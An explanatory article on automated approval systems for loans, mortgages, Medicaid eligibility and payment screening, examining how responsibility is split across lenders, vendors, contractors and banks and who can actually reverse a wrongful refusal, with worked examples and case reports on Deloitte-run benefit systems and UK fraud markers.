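# Automated approval systems and the power to reverse their decisions

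## What an automated approval system is and what it means to reverse one

An automated approval system is software that grants, delays or refuses a request, or largely determines the outcome. Banks use such systems for loans and payments, insurers for medical treatments, public agencies for benefits, and employers for job applications and work accounts. Often several organisations each run one part of the process, so the person who takes a complaint may be unable to change a refusal, even when it is wrong and everyone involved suspects it is.

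In an invented example, a woman who has come home after six years abroad applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's written lending policy requires staff to count foreign earnings, and hers are high enough to qualify, but the bank's software has no field for them. It compares her credit score with a cut-off and rejects her application within seconds. She phones the bank, and a clerk who can see the score but cannot change it sends her to the credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. The bureau finds few records in her file but no errors, and tells her that the score comes from a software company's formula. The software company, which does not deal with borrowers, replies that the bank chose the cut-off, so she phones the bank again and reaches the same clerk.

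Nobody in this story has told her anything false. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, describes a real parallel in hiring. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, and every company rejected him. He sued Workday, which says that its software only evaluates qualifications and that the employer chooses. In June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed the case to proceed, but that ruling does not settle whether the software discriminated against him.

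### The parts of a system

A gate is a step in an approval system that can stop a request by itself, such as the score cut-off or a fraud check. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on its own applicants or customers, here the bank. A vendor is a company that supplies the data, score, model or software for a gate, so the bureau and the software company are both vendors. A gate can also produce a hold, where the request waits for a check but has not been formally refused. The woman's case is a wrongful refusal because her request met the rules the bank was supposed to apply.

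None of this requires machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of receiving them from a programmer. The cut-off is a comparison of two numbers. In *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper about learning machines, Matthias contrasts them with conventional programs, in which a programmer can inspect and change every statement at any moment. Her refusal is therefore easy to understand, but she has no way to reach someone with the authority to depart from the rule or rewrite it.

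### Explaining, overriding, appealing, compensating

Suppose she complains again, this time with some success. The bank might explain the refusal by telling her the score and the cut-off, which could help her dispute it but wouldn't give her the loan. A loan officer might override the system, meaning that the deployer's own staff depart from its output in a particular case. Or she might appeal, and a panel or tribunal with authority over the bank's decision might replace it with another. The bank might also compensate her months later, after she has given up on whatever she wanted the loan for.

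Compensation is the one people most readily mistake for a correction. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on a book by Dan Davies, gives the example of a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff. A guest arrives to find the room not ready, and the desk clerk offers a voucher when the guest needs a room. The law can encourage the same confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often equate responsibility with liability, and that focusing on who must pay for a harm distracts them from asking who must answer for it.

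Reversal power is a person's ability to change the outcome that takes effect, in time for the change to matter. A loan officer who marks an application "approved" has changed only the record if a separate fraud check still blocks the money. A panel that grants a home loan after the seller has found another buyer has acted too late. A reviewer who could have granted the loan but chose to uphold the refusal still had reversal power, because having the power does not require using it.

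A right to speak to a human guarantees much less. The hotel guest speaks to a human, and so does the woman each time she phones the bank. Even a reviewer who must sign off on a decision might simply confirm the software's recommendation. This can be called nominal review, because the sign-off is on record but nobody has judged the case independently. Montgomery notes that such a record shows a human decision but not whether approval was the only practical choice. She would count oversight as real if someone can challenge, override or explain the system. Requiring the power to reverse a decision is a stricter test, because a person who can only explain the outcome fails it.

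### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that "accountability" had come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions. He narrowed it to a relationship in which an actor, either an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing the scoring rules would not make the bank accountable in this sense, because transparency does not oblige any particular forum to examine them. Consulting the public before the bank buys the software would not do so either, because Bovens's definition covers only conduct that has already taken place.

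Bovens wrote "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. He also counts a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision as a consequence. In that case accountability and reversal power overlap, but either can exist without the other. A regulator could question the bank, find its software at fault and fine it without getting the woman her loan. A loan officer who overrides the system on a whim has reversal power but may answer to nobody.

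The definition also leaves open who belongs to the forum. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, combine it with moral philosophy and argue that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place there. Without that addition, a bank could be fully accountable to its supervisors and owners without owing a refused applicant any answer.

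### Four diagnoses

Philosophers and social scientists have given at least four accounts of how responsibility is lost in cases like these. The accounts overlap, but they locate the fault in different places and so lead to different remedies.

The oldest is the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the usual responses of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, and argued for judging each person by what that person caused and could have done differently. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson rebuts the excuses people use to avoid such judgment. If "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" excuses one person, it excuses each of the others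 too, leaving nobody responsible for something that people plainly did. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that such mistakes were likely. People who say "I had no choice" usually had options, but unpleasant ones.

Thompson concedes that this only goes so far, because the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. To prevent future harm, he proposes that an organisation or a government appoint named overseers to watch how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if a known defect persists. The overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and he admits that the two conflict. He also sees the irony of responding to the problem of many hands by adding more people.

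His examples are mostly large organisations, and a chain of separate companies is a harder case. Bovens suggests that outsiders who cannot tell which official did what can hold the whole organisation to account. In the loan case there are three organisations, so outsiders would still have to work out which one is responsible. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, where several people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The loan case seems to be one of fragmented responsibility. The bank is responsible for the cut-off and the missing field, the software company for the way its formula treats a thin file, and the bureau for the accuracy of the file. Even if each answers fully for its own part, that does not get the woman a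 loan.

Computers add to the problem in ways that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisit her four barriers to accountability. When many hands are involved, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. When people treat "bugs" as unavoidable, it is hard to tell whether anyone was at fault. Blaming the computer hides the people who ought to answer for the harm. Software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them in their terms of service. This last barrier suggests making vendors liable, a legal remedy that Thompson's overseers would not supply.

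Matthias's claim that there is a responsibility gap is narrower than its popularity suggests. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Normally the operator answers for a machine that works to specification, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. This division fails when a machine keeps learning in use. He imagines a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the behaviour, and the machine has no defect in the ordinary sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed. He calls for changes in moral practice and legislation but does not work them out, though he notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents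 through insurance and taxation.

A fixed cut-off falls outside this gap on his own account. A neural network that a company trains once and then freezes is an intermediate case, since testers can probe its behaviour but cannot directly inspect what it has learned. Even for a system that never stops learning, his argument is about blame for an output that nobody could foresee, and people may still be able to change that output. For example, a bank that does not know why a model gave a low score can still lend the money. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, hold that at least one person must have both an informed understanding of outcomes and decisive control over them, and that designers should specify that role in advance.

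Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) focuses more on where complaints go than on blame. Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that breaks the link between the people a decision affects and the operation of the system that made it. In the hotel example, one manager cut the staff and the company could easily name that manager, so there is no problem of many hands. But the guest's complaint never reaches the manager. The remedy is therefore to repair the link, so that a complaint reaches someone who can act on it.

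A Working Library also quotes what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, which is that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. Taken literally, this conflicts with arrangements Bovens describes, in which a minister answers to parliament for what subordinates did. But it seems right for the clerk at the bank, and it explains why shouting at the clerk achieves nothing.

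Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a human who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, because they believed that too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they inferred it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor, although it also found systemic problems at the plant. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that the focus on them hid the roles of the people who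 designed the controls, the managers who cut corners on maintenance and the regulators who tolerated it.

The remedy is to match blame to control, either by giving the nearest human more control or by moving the blame to those who have it. But the crumple zone concept comes from accidents and applies imperfectly to approvals, because a refused loan leads to a phone call rather than the public inquiry, with its pressure to blame someone, that follows a meltdown. A reviewer who signs off refusals all day is in the crumple zone only if someone eventually investigates. Until then, the accountability sink describes the situation better.

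Davies's diagnosis is the most useful of the four for understanding whether a refusal can be undone, because the other three mainly concern who deserves blame. But its evidence is the least rigorous, relying more on telling examples than on a measurement of how often complaints fail to arrive.

### What automation adds

Most of this is older than computers. Bovens wrote of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions" in public bodies where decisions cross many desks and pass through committees, and his explanation did not depend on software. A Working Library argues that companies and governments were already good at building accountability sinks, and that AI enlarges the practice. So removing the software would not by itself give the woman anyone to appeal to. But automation does change the problem in a few respects.

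Automated approval differs from human approval in scale and speed. A loan officer who misreads the lending policy harms the applicants at one desk, whereas a field missing from an automated system affects every returning emigrant at every branch. Matthias argues that human supervision becomes impossible when a machine acts too fast and handles too many variables for anyone to follow, as when it controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. Speed matters more for card payments than for mortgages, where a bank could wait a day for a person to look.

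The loss of discretion at the front line probably matters most to the woman with the thin file. An old-fashioned loan officer could have looked at her foreign payslips and made an allowance. The Blog of the APA (2023) observes, in a discussion of loan applicants, that a computer can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive. A clerk who hears about the payslips has nowhere to enter them. But the same post points out that human lenders can be biased against people of colour, and that software which learns from their past decisions can reproduce the bias. Uniform rules also have a practical advantage over discretion, because if the bank adds a field for foreign earnings, every later applicant who has such earnings benefits, provided that the complaint reaches someone who is allowed to add the field.

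## How one approval is divided among several organisations

Mortgage lending involves more organisations than the bank loan in the earlier example, because many lenders sell the mortgages they make. In the United States they often sell to Fannie Mae, a government-backed company, and must follow its rules to do so. Suppose the woman who worked abroad for six years applies to one of these lenders for a mortgage.

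The lender must first establish who she is, usually by comparing her details with a vendor's records, and a six-year gap in her address history might be enough for her to fail this check. It then obtains her credit file and the score based on it, as the bank did. A fraud model checks for signs of a stolen identity or invented income. The lender's own rules limit her debts relative to her income, among other things, and Fannie Mae's eligibility rules determine whether it will buy the loan. US law also requires the lender to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that she can repay. The order varies, and some lenders add other steps, such as screening names against sanctions lists and shared fraud lists. The table shows a typical division of authority.

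| Gate | Who sets it | Who sees the reason for a refusal | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The law requires it; the lender picks the method and often a vendor | The vendor, and the lender's staff if the vendor passes on the mismatch | The lender's staff, by accepting other documents |
| Credit file | The bureau, from data that creditors report | The bureau, the lender, and the applicant if she asks for a copy | The bureau or the creditor that reported an entry, by correcting it |
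| Score | The score company sets the formula; the lender or the loan's buyer sets any cut-off | The score company in full; the lender and the applicant get a few main reasons | Whoever set the cut-off; nobody adjusts the score by hand |
| Fraud model | A vendor often builds it; the lender sets the threshold | The lender's fraud team, often not the loan officer or the applicant | The fraud team |
| Lender's policy rules | The lender's credit department | The loan officer | A senior underwriter, if the lender allows exceptions |
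| Buyer's eligibility rules | Fannie Mae or another buyer | The lender | The buyer; the lender can avoid the rule by keeping the loan or selling it elsewhere |
| Regulator's requirements | Legislators and regulators | The lender's compliance staff | Nobody at the lender, though staff can show that she meets the requirement |

Her loan officer can see several of these reasons but can override few of the checks. Lenders often withhold the fraud model's reasons even from their own front-line staff, so that fraudsters cannot learn what to avoid.

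### What a lender can do after an unfavourable result

Fannie Mae supplies lenders with Desktop Underwriter (DU), software that checks mortgage applications against Fannie Mae's standards. Underwriting means judging a loan's risk and deciding whether to make the loan. DU has four main results. "Approve/Eligible" means the risk and the loan's features are acceptable. "Approve/Ineligible" means the risk is acceptable but the loan breaks another rule, for example by being too large. "Refer with Caution" means the risk is too high for DU, and "Out of Scope" means DU cannot assess that kind of loan.

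None of these is formally a refusal. According to the training page *Desktop Underwriter (DU) Basics*, DU makes a recommendation, and only the underwriter can make the credit decision. Fannie Mae's *Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2015) requires a lender that receives an Approve/Ineligible result to judge for itself whether the reason for the ineligibility adds to the risk.

Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019) sets out the steps a lender takes after the worst risk result. The lender checks that it recorded the borrower's income, assets and debts accurately, and resubmits the application if it left out anything meaningful. It also checks the credit report for errors and looks for relevant facts that DU never received, including extenuating circumstances behind serious past credit problems. If DU returns the same result after a resubmission, the lender may underwrite the loan manually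 under Fannie Mae's rules and still sell it, if the loan type allows this. So the woman's foreign payslips might save her application, either as data for DU or as evidence for a human underwriter.

But the lender takes on risk when it uses that discretion. A lender that sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae guarantees that the loan meets the rules, and may have to buy it back if it does not. A favourable DU result can bring a limited waiver of some of these guarantees, but a Refer with Caution result brings no waiver, so a lender may prefer not to make the loan even when it is permitted to.

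Another company's rules can turn the same recommendation into a veto. Windsor Mortgage's *Prime Jumbo 2 AUS* covers a programme for jumbo mortgages, which are generally too large for Fannie Mae to buy. Windsor accepts only Fannie Mae's automated underwriting software, DU, for the programme and does not allow loans with a Caution or Out of Scope result. Staff who follow these rules cannot approve borrowers without a favourable DU result, even though Fannie Mae has not refused them anything. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar shift from advice to decision in its SCHUFA judgment, which concerned credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

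Correcting the data is also complicated. Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) requires the lender to act if DU missed negative information in the credit report, such as an earlier foreclosure, that would change the result. When a credit report marks an account as possibly belonging to somebody else, DU still counts it in the risk assessment. On a loan with an income limit, a lender that finds the borrower earns more than she stated must submit the case again, so a correction that helps her pass one check could put her over the income limit. An older copy of Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* also lists a warning about excessive resubmissions, which may mean that someone is manipulating the data. The warning does not change DU's recommendation, but it might discourage a cautious loan officer from trying again.

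For borrowers with no credit score, Fannie Mae's *Eligibility Requirements for Loans with Nontraditional Credit* (2024) requires the lender to check all three major bureaus and then establish an acceptable credit history from other evidence. This route does not cover the woman, because she has a score, although a low one.

### Who can reverse a refusal

The definition of reversal power suggests a working test, though not an established one. A person can reverse a case only if they are allowed to set aside every gate that refused it, either by overriding the gate's result or by changing the data or rule behind it so that the request passes.

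A person can reverse a case alone if they may set aside every gate that refused it. Otherwise, several people may be able to reverse it together, as long as each of those gates can be set aside by at least one of them. If the case was refused by any gate that nobody may set aside, nobody can reverse it.

If only the lender's debt limit stopped the woman's mortgage, a senior underwriter with authority to make exceptions can reverse the refusal alone. If the fraud model stopped it too, the fraud team must also act, and either the underwriter or the team can leave her without a loan by doing nothing. She might not learn about the fraud model at first, because a chain that stops at the first refusal has not yet run its later gates. The underwriter has to apply the test again after each new refusal.

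Cases that nobody can fix in time are more common than cases that nobody can ever fix, because somebody can usually change the rule eventually. Colorado had this problem with Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024), a letter by three advocacy groups, reports that advocates asked the state to pause coverage terminations for people who depend on long-term care, because the state was not processing these people's paperwork on time. In February 2024 an official replied that the software could not pause terminations for this group and that adding the function would take a great deal of work. The state later confirmed that about 6,000 people had lost coverage at the end of that month, and roughly as many a month later.

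### How small errors add up

Suppose an applicant must pass six gates, each of which wrongly stops 2% of eligible applicants, and that the errors are independent. An eligible applicant passes all six with probability 0.98^6, or about 88.6%, so the chain wrongly stops about 11.4% of the people it should approve. Each gate's owner can truthfully report an error rate of 2%, and the higher rate may go unnoticed unless somebody measures the whole chain.

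Out of 10,000 eligible applicants, about 1,142 would be wrongly refused. If every application goes through all six gates, about 1,085 of those people fail at only one, so a single override would be enough if the complaint reached the right person. But a reviewer with authority over only one gate could reverse about 181 of the wrongful refusals, or 16%. A reviewer with authority over five gates could reverse about 942, but could not help the 200 people whom the sixth gate refused.

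Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a thin credit file could upset the identity check, the score and the fraud model at once. In the extreme case all six gates refuse the same 200 people, and the overall error rate falls to 2%. Yet each of those people would need someone to set aside six gates, and the reviewer with authority over five could not help any of them. Overlapping errors reduce the number of wrongful refusals but make each one harder to reverse. (If the errors never overlapped at all, the rate would be 12%, so the independent case is already close to the maximum.)

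### When a contractor controls the code

An agency can have full legal authority over a decision and still depend on a contractor to carry it out. Texas uses the Texas Integrated Eligibility Redesign System (TIERS), which the consulting company Deloitte develops and maintains, to determine who qualifies for Medicaid and food assistance. In January 2024, the three groups responsible for the later letter asked the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, to investigate Deloitte.

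The National Health Law Program's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) describes how TIERS handles coverage renewals. TIERS searches the person's existing file and electronic data sources, then applies the eligibility rules without any action by a caseworker. If it cannot confirm that the person still qualifies, it generates a renewal form. If the person does not return the form within 30 days, TIERS ends the coverage, again without a caseworker. Only 2.9% of Texans due for renewal were renewed automatically, compared with a national average of 32%. The complaint attributes the gap to the software, though state policy on which data to accept might explain part of it.

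The software caused some errors by applying the rules wrongly. Newborns on Medicaid are entitled to a year of coverage even if their family's income changes, but Texas staff warned in 2023 that a glitch was about to deny it to hundreds or thousands of them. Other people lost coverage for failing to send documents they had sent. In emails to their superiors, staff counted more than 20 active faults and said about 68,000 people wrongly lost coverage in May 2023 and did not get it back until August.

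The complaint is one side's case, and the staff who wrote the emails did not give their names. But Upturn and its partners point out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reported similar problems. Federal officials had told the office that about 100,000 eligible people in Texas lost coverage because of system errors. In some cases TIERS had ended coverage without processing a form the person had returned, and in others it had miscalculated how long coverage lasts after a birth.

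Deloitte has called the complaint's allegations "without merit". A spokesperson for the Texas agency said it would keep working with federal officials to make renewals run smoothly, according to The Texas Tribune's *Federal complaint faults Texas Medicaid software glitches for removal errors* (2024). Sometimes the parties disagree even about what happened in a single case. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (2026) describes a woman with Down syndrome whom Texas wrongly enrolled in a limited women's health programme in 2023. The state admits that mistake but says her Medicaid coverage never lapsed, which her lawyer disputes.

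#### What staff could correct

Caseworkers could work around some faults by hand. KFF Health News, in *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (2024), found 45 active workarounds in Texas in 2023, one of them nearly 14 years old. In its $295 million Texas contract, Deloitte described workarounds as a way to continue operations without affecting people's benefits. But the agency's spokesperson acknowledged that staff may take longer to process cases that need complex workarounds.

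Caseworkers could not correct some other errors on screen. In reply to a public-records request, published as MuckRock's *Texas Change Requests 2.0*, the agency said that some user-reported problems require scripts that change data directly in the database. It had more than 10,000 records of such requests for 2023 alone.

An appeal could run into the same obstacle. A lawyer told Upturn and its partners about a client with disabilities who was in a programme that paid her costs under Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled people. In early 2023 an automatic update of the federal poverty figures moved her to a less generous programme. Agency staff agreed this was wrong, but one of them asked the lawyer to go ahead with a hearing because the IT ticket to restore the coverage was still pending. In June the agency conceded the error, and the hearing officer gave it 10 days to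 correct it. The agency took until November, while staff blamed computer problems and unfinished repair tickets. Meanwhile, she postponed treatment because she could not afford all the co-payments. In January 2024 another automatic update removed her from the programme again.

The hearing officer had the legal authority to set the refusal aside, and the agency agreed with the decision, but the woman's coverage still depended on what was in TIERS. Passing the reversal test therefore requires both authority over the gate and someone who can get the reversal applied in the software in time.

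#### How states ask and pay for changes

Changing the software itself can take much longer. Texas has a waiting list of several years for changes, according to KFF Health News, and ranks them partly by how many people they affect, so a fault that harms only a few people may go unfixed for a long time. States with Deloitte systems also face a yearly cap on the hours of work or the number of updates. When Florida asked about rewriting the notices that tell people their coverage is ending, Deloitte estimated that the work would take about 28,000 hours, more than twice the 12,600 that the state sets aside each year. A Deloitte manager acknowledged under cross-examination that extra hours mean more revenue. The company later offered a narrower version that would take 12,000 hours.

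Who pays for a fix can depend on what the parties call the problem. Deloitte says it repairs defects without charge, and that a change request is different, such as an update to reflect a new policy. In Kentucky, a woman lost her coverage in June 2023, and a fault then blocked her new online application. A lawyer quickly got her benefits back, but the state called the underlying problem a limitation of the system and not a technical issue. It submitted a change request that cost $522,455, and the first phase arrived ten months after she lost coverage. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing such systems and 75% of the cost of running them, which may weaken a state's incentive to bargain.

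Kenneth Smith, the executive in charge of this work at Deloitte, argues that the states own the systems and direct how they operate, that some changes take only a day, and that Deloitte is often not the cause of a delay. He has a point, since a contractor should not rewrite eligibility rules on its own initiative. But a state may own a system without being able to alter it. NPR reports that Michigan's auditor found in 2010 that the state had not made sure it could maintain its Deloitte system independently, because the contractor had not passed on the necessary knowledge and skills. Michigan now says that it can. Where a state cannot, a correction requires both the state, which has the authority to order it, and the contractor, which has the ability to make it.

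A 2025 federal law tightened work requirements for food assistance and introduced them for many people on Medicaid, so states are paying contractors to reprogram these systems. Word & Brown's *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (2026) reports a price of $1.6 million for the initial changes in Kentucky and a Deloitte estimate of at least $12 million for Illinois.

In Texas, the backlog of Medicaid applications grew from about 1,600 in January 2026 to more than 210,000 in August (Texas Public Radio, *Texas' Medicaid application backlog grows to more than 210,000, state data shows*, 2026). These applications are delayed, not refused, and the software is only one cause. State officials and advocates also blamed stricter requirements in *More than 200,000 Texans are waiting for Medicaid approval* (Huff and Keemahill, 2026). The agency says its workload has grown faster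 than its staff. In *Texas health agency asks lawmakers for additional funding* (KERA News, 2026), an advocate who used to work at the agency expects it to keep using its current systems, which rely heavily on manual work, for about eight more years. Until then, she argues, only more workers can clear a backlog.

### How developers see their own part

TIERS has one main contractor, but many newer systems combine components from several companies. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), by the legal and computing researchers Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, examines this arrangement. It defines an algorithmic supply chain as a group of organisations, linked by flows of data, that together produce a result none of them produces alone. For example, a lender might use one company's fraud model, which runs on a second company's computers and draws on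 a third company's identity service.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that the companies and data flows in such a chain keep changing, and that many chains depend on a few large providers. Each organisation can see only a short way along the chain, up to what they call its accountability horizon. Their paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how often this prevents a correction. But this limited view could make the reversal test harder to apply, because somebody has to know which gates refused a case before anyone can set them all aside.

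David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus studied the same division of work from the developers' side. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), they interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines for responsible AI. The engineers often thought that the questions in the guidelines were not theirs to answer and that they lacked the power or knowledge to answer them. They were building components that other people would combine into products, and they tended to see possible harms as the responsibility of whoever worked before or after them. Widder and Nafus partly blame the guidelines, which assume that a developer can see and control the whole system. They would rather ask developers to answer for the relationships they do have, including those with their component suppliers and the people who use their work.

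Interviews with 27 people cannot establish how common this attitude is. But Upturn and its partners quote a Deloitte manager who described something similar within a single company when he testified in the Florida case. He knew that Deloitte helped to produce Medicaid notices in more than 20 states, but he had no details of how this was done in the other states, and he had not looked at the Oregon project because it was not under his control.

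Deloitte built Tennessee's system on the framework and basic rules engine of Georgia's, but it handles faults state by state. The reason Smith gave KFF Health News is that each system is too customised for a problem in one to apply directly to another. The advocates suspect shared faults because the symptoms are similar. Newborns, for example, lost coverage in both Tennessee and Texas. Such similarities give Deloitte a reason to check the other states when a fault turns up in one, but they do not prove that the same code is responsible.

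## Alerts, payment holds and shared fraud lists

When a bank puts a payment on hold, the customer has no refusal to appeal against. Suppose the woman who worked abroad has found a mortgage lender and transfers her savings home to pay the deposit. A bank's software puts the transfer on hold because her name resembles that of someone under sanctions. If the money arrives after the seller's deadline, she may lose the house.

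Many of these holds result from sanctions screening or monitoring for money laundering. Sanctions are government orders that forbid dealings with particular people, organisations or countries. Banks look for breaches by comparing names with lists, usually before a cross-border payment goes out. Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime, and banks look for it in patterns of behaviour, such as money that enters and leaves an account within minutes. They often detect a pattern only after the money has gone, but may then hold later payments or close the account.

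### From an alert to a release or a report

Sanctions screening compares one string of text with another to find similarities, according to the *Sanctions Screening Guidance* from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. The software checks the names and addresses of the sender and recipient, the banks involved and often the reference the sender typed. It compares them with government lists and any lists the bank keeps itself. An exact comparison would miss a sanctioned person whose name has several spellings, so banks also use "fuzzy matching", which picks up names that look or sound alike. A looser setting catches more sanctioned people but also stops more innocent people with similar names.

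A match produces an alert. The Wolfsberg Group does not treat an alert in itself as a sign of sanctions risk. A reviewer compares details such as the date and place of birth with those on the list, and some banks require two people to approve each decision. If the details clearly differ, the reviewer releases the payment and records the reason. If the payment message contains no date of birth, somebody has to ask for it, and the payment stays on hold until the answer arrives.

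Difficult alerts go to a more specialised team. The National Law Review's *Wolfsberg Group Releases Guidance Negative News Screening* describes this arrangement for a related check, which searches news reports for links between customers and financial crime. First-level staff work through large numbers of alerts under fixed rules, and specialists handle the ones the rules cannot settle. The clerk who answers the customer's call is often on neither team.

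If a sanctions match is genuine, a US bank must freeze or reject the payment, depending on the sanctions, and report it to the Treasury within ten business days. Frozen money generally stays frozen until the Treasury licenses its release or lifts the sanctions.

If staff suspect money laundering, the bank reports its suspicion to a government agency (in the UK, the National Crime Agency). A UK bank that makes a suspicious payment without the agency's consent may itself commit an offence. The law treats silence for seven working days as consent. A refusal starts a further 31-day freeze, which a court can extend by up to 186 days.

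The penalties give banks a reason to be cautious. As the Wolfsberg Group notes, liability for breaching sanctions is strict, so a bank can be liable even for an honest mistake. Delaying an innocent customer usually costs the bank much less.

### Payments that pass through several banks

A cross-border transfer often travels through one or more intermediary banks, and each can stop it. The Wolfsberg Group advises every bank to choose its lists and settings to suit its own risks. A global bank might apply American, EU, UN and home-country sanctions everywhere, while a small bank might apply only those of its own country. Even banks that use the same vendor's software can get different results.

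The woman's transfer might therefore pass the check at her foreign bank but be stopped by an intermediary. She is not the intermediary's customer, so its staff may refuse to speak to her. Her bank can send them her date of birth but cannot release the money, and even if the intermediary releases it, the receiving bank can still stop it. Under the reversal test, each bank that stops the transfer has to clear it.

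Wrongful holds add up from bank to bank, as errors do across the gates of a mortgage application. They also tend to fall on the same people. If four banks handle the woman's transfer, it could need four releases, and so could her next one. A bank can prevent repeated false alerts by adding a customer it has cleared to what the industry calls a "good guys" list, but this doesn't prevent alerts at the other three banks.

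### Why queues form

A hypothetical bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 100 are illicit. Its software catches 99 of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,900, or about 5,000. Staff therefore receive about 5,100 alerts a day, 98% of them for legitimate payments. Most alerts are false because legitimate payments far outnumber illicit ones, even though the software misjudges only a small share of the payments it checks.

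At ten minutes each, 5,100 alerts take 850 staff hours. With 700 hours available, staff clear 4,200 alerts and leave about 900 for the next day. After ten such days, about 9,000 are waiting. If staff take alerts in order of arrival, a new alert then waits about 2.1 days (9,000 ÷ 4,200) while they clear the backlog.

The calculation uses the reasoning behind Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

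L = λW

Here L is the average number of items in a queue, λ (lambda) is the average number arriving per day, and W is the average number of days each item spends there. Dividing L by λ gives the average wait. The law applies to long-run averages in a stable queue, where items leave as fast as they arrive. The bank's queue is still growing, so the wait in the example is the backlog divided by the number of alerts that staff clear per day. Each further day adds about five hours to the wait, and after thirty days a new alert waits more than six days.

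Hiring staff for the missing 150 hours would stop the queue from growing but would not shorten it. Working 950 hours a day, staff could clear 5,700 alerts, and the backlog would amount to fifteen days' work. Without the extra hours, staff could keep up by spending just over eight minutes on each alert, but their reviews might become more careless. The bank could also reduce its false alerts from 0.5% of legitimate payments to about 0.41%, although stricter matching might let more illicit payments through. Even a team large enough for an average day can fall behind, because adding a new list can cause a sudden spike in alerts, as the Wolfsberg Group warns.

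Banks seldom publish their false-alert rates, so it is hard to say how realistic the example is. People in the industry often say that 90% to 95% of alerts are false, usually without publishing a method. In FinTech Global's *Who is the owner of compliance decisions in automated systems?*, Andrew Davies of ComplyAdvantage says that false alerts can take up to 85% of an analyst's manual workload. His figure is a share of working time, while the example's 98% is a share of alerts. The two would be consistent if a false alert took ten minutes and a genuine one about an hour and a half. But Davies offers no data, and he uses the figure to argue for automation, which his company sells.

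### Fraud markers shared between companies

An entry on a shared fraud list can affect every application a person makes for years, whereas a hold affects only one payment. In the UK, the largest such list belongs to Cifas, a not-for-profit fraud prevention service. When a member, such as a bank, concludes that someone has committed fraud, it can enter a "marker" against that person's name for other members to see. Setfords, a law firm that challenges these markers, says a marker for application fraud can last up to six years. The firm also names two similar UK databases, SIRA and National Hunter.

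Members are supposed to meet a standard of proof before they enter a marker. Chambers and Partners' *Blacklisted removing a marker from a fraud database* (2022) sets out several conditions, including reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime, and evidence strong enough for the member to report that person to the police with confidence.

The consequences can be severe when a member gets this wrong. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK financial companies and their customers, lists closed bank accounts, failed attempts to open new ones and rejected mortgage applications in *Fraud markers*. In one of its cases, Halifax approved Ms I's mortgage in 2016, then recorded a marker for application fraud against her in 2017. She found out only in 2022, after she applied to Halifax for a credit card. Halifax rejected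 her complaint but agreed to remove the marker.

#### Who can remove a marker

Anyone can ask Cifas for a copy of the data it holds about them, and Cifas names the organisation that filed each entry. Under Cifas' *Disputing information held about you*, the person first complains to that organisation, which can remove the entry if it upholds the complaint. The organisation has up to eight weeks to give a final response. Cifas will review the case only after that, and aims to finish within a month. It checks whether the organisation followed the right procedures but cannot recommend a financial award.

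The company that filed the marker may not reconsider after its final response. *Cifas Marker*, from the financial app company Revolut, tells customers that complaining to the company again will not overturn its decision, although going to Cifas might help. For the woman buying a house, eight weeks and then another month could be longer than the seller will wait.

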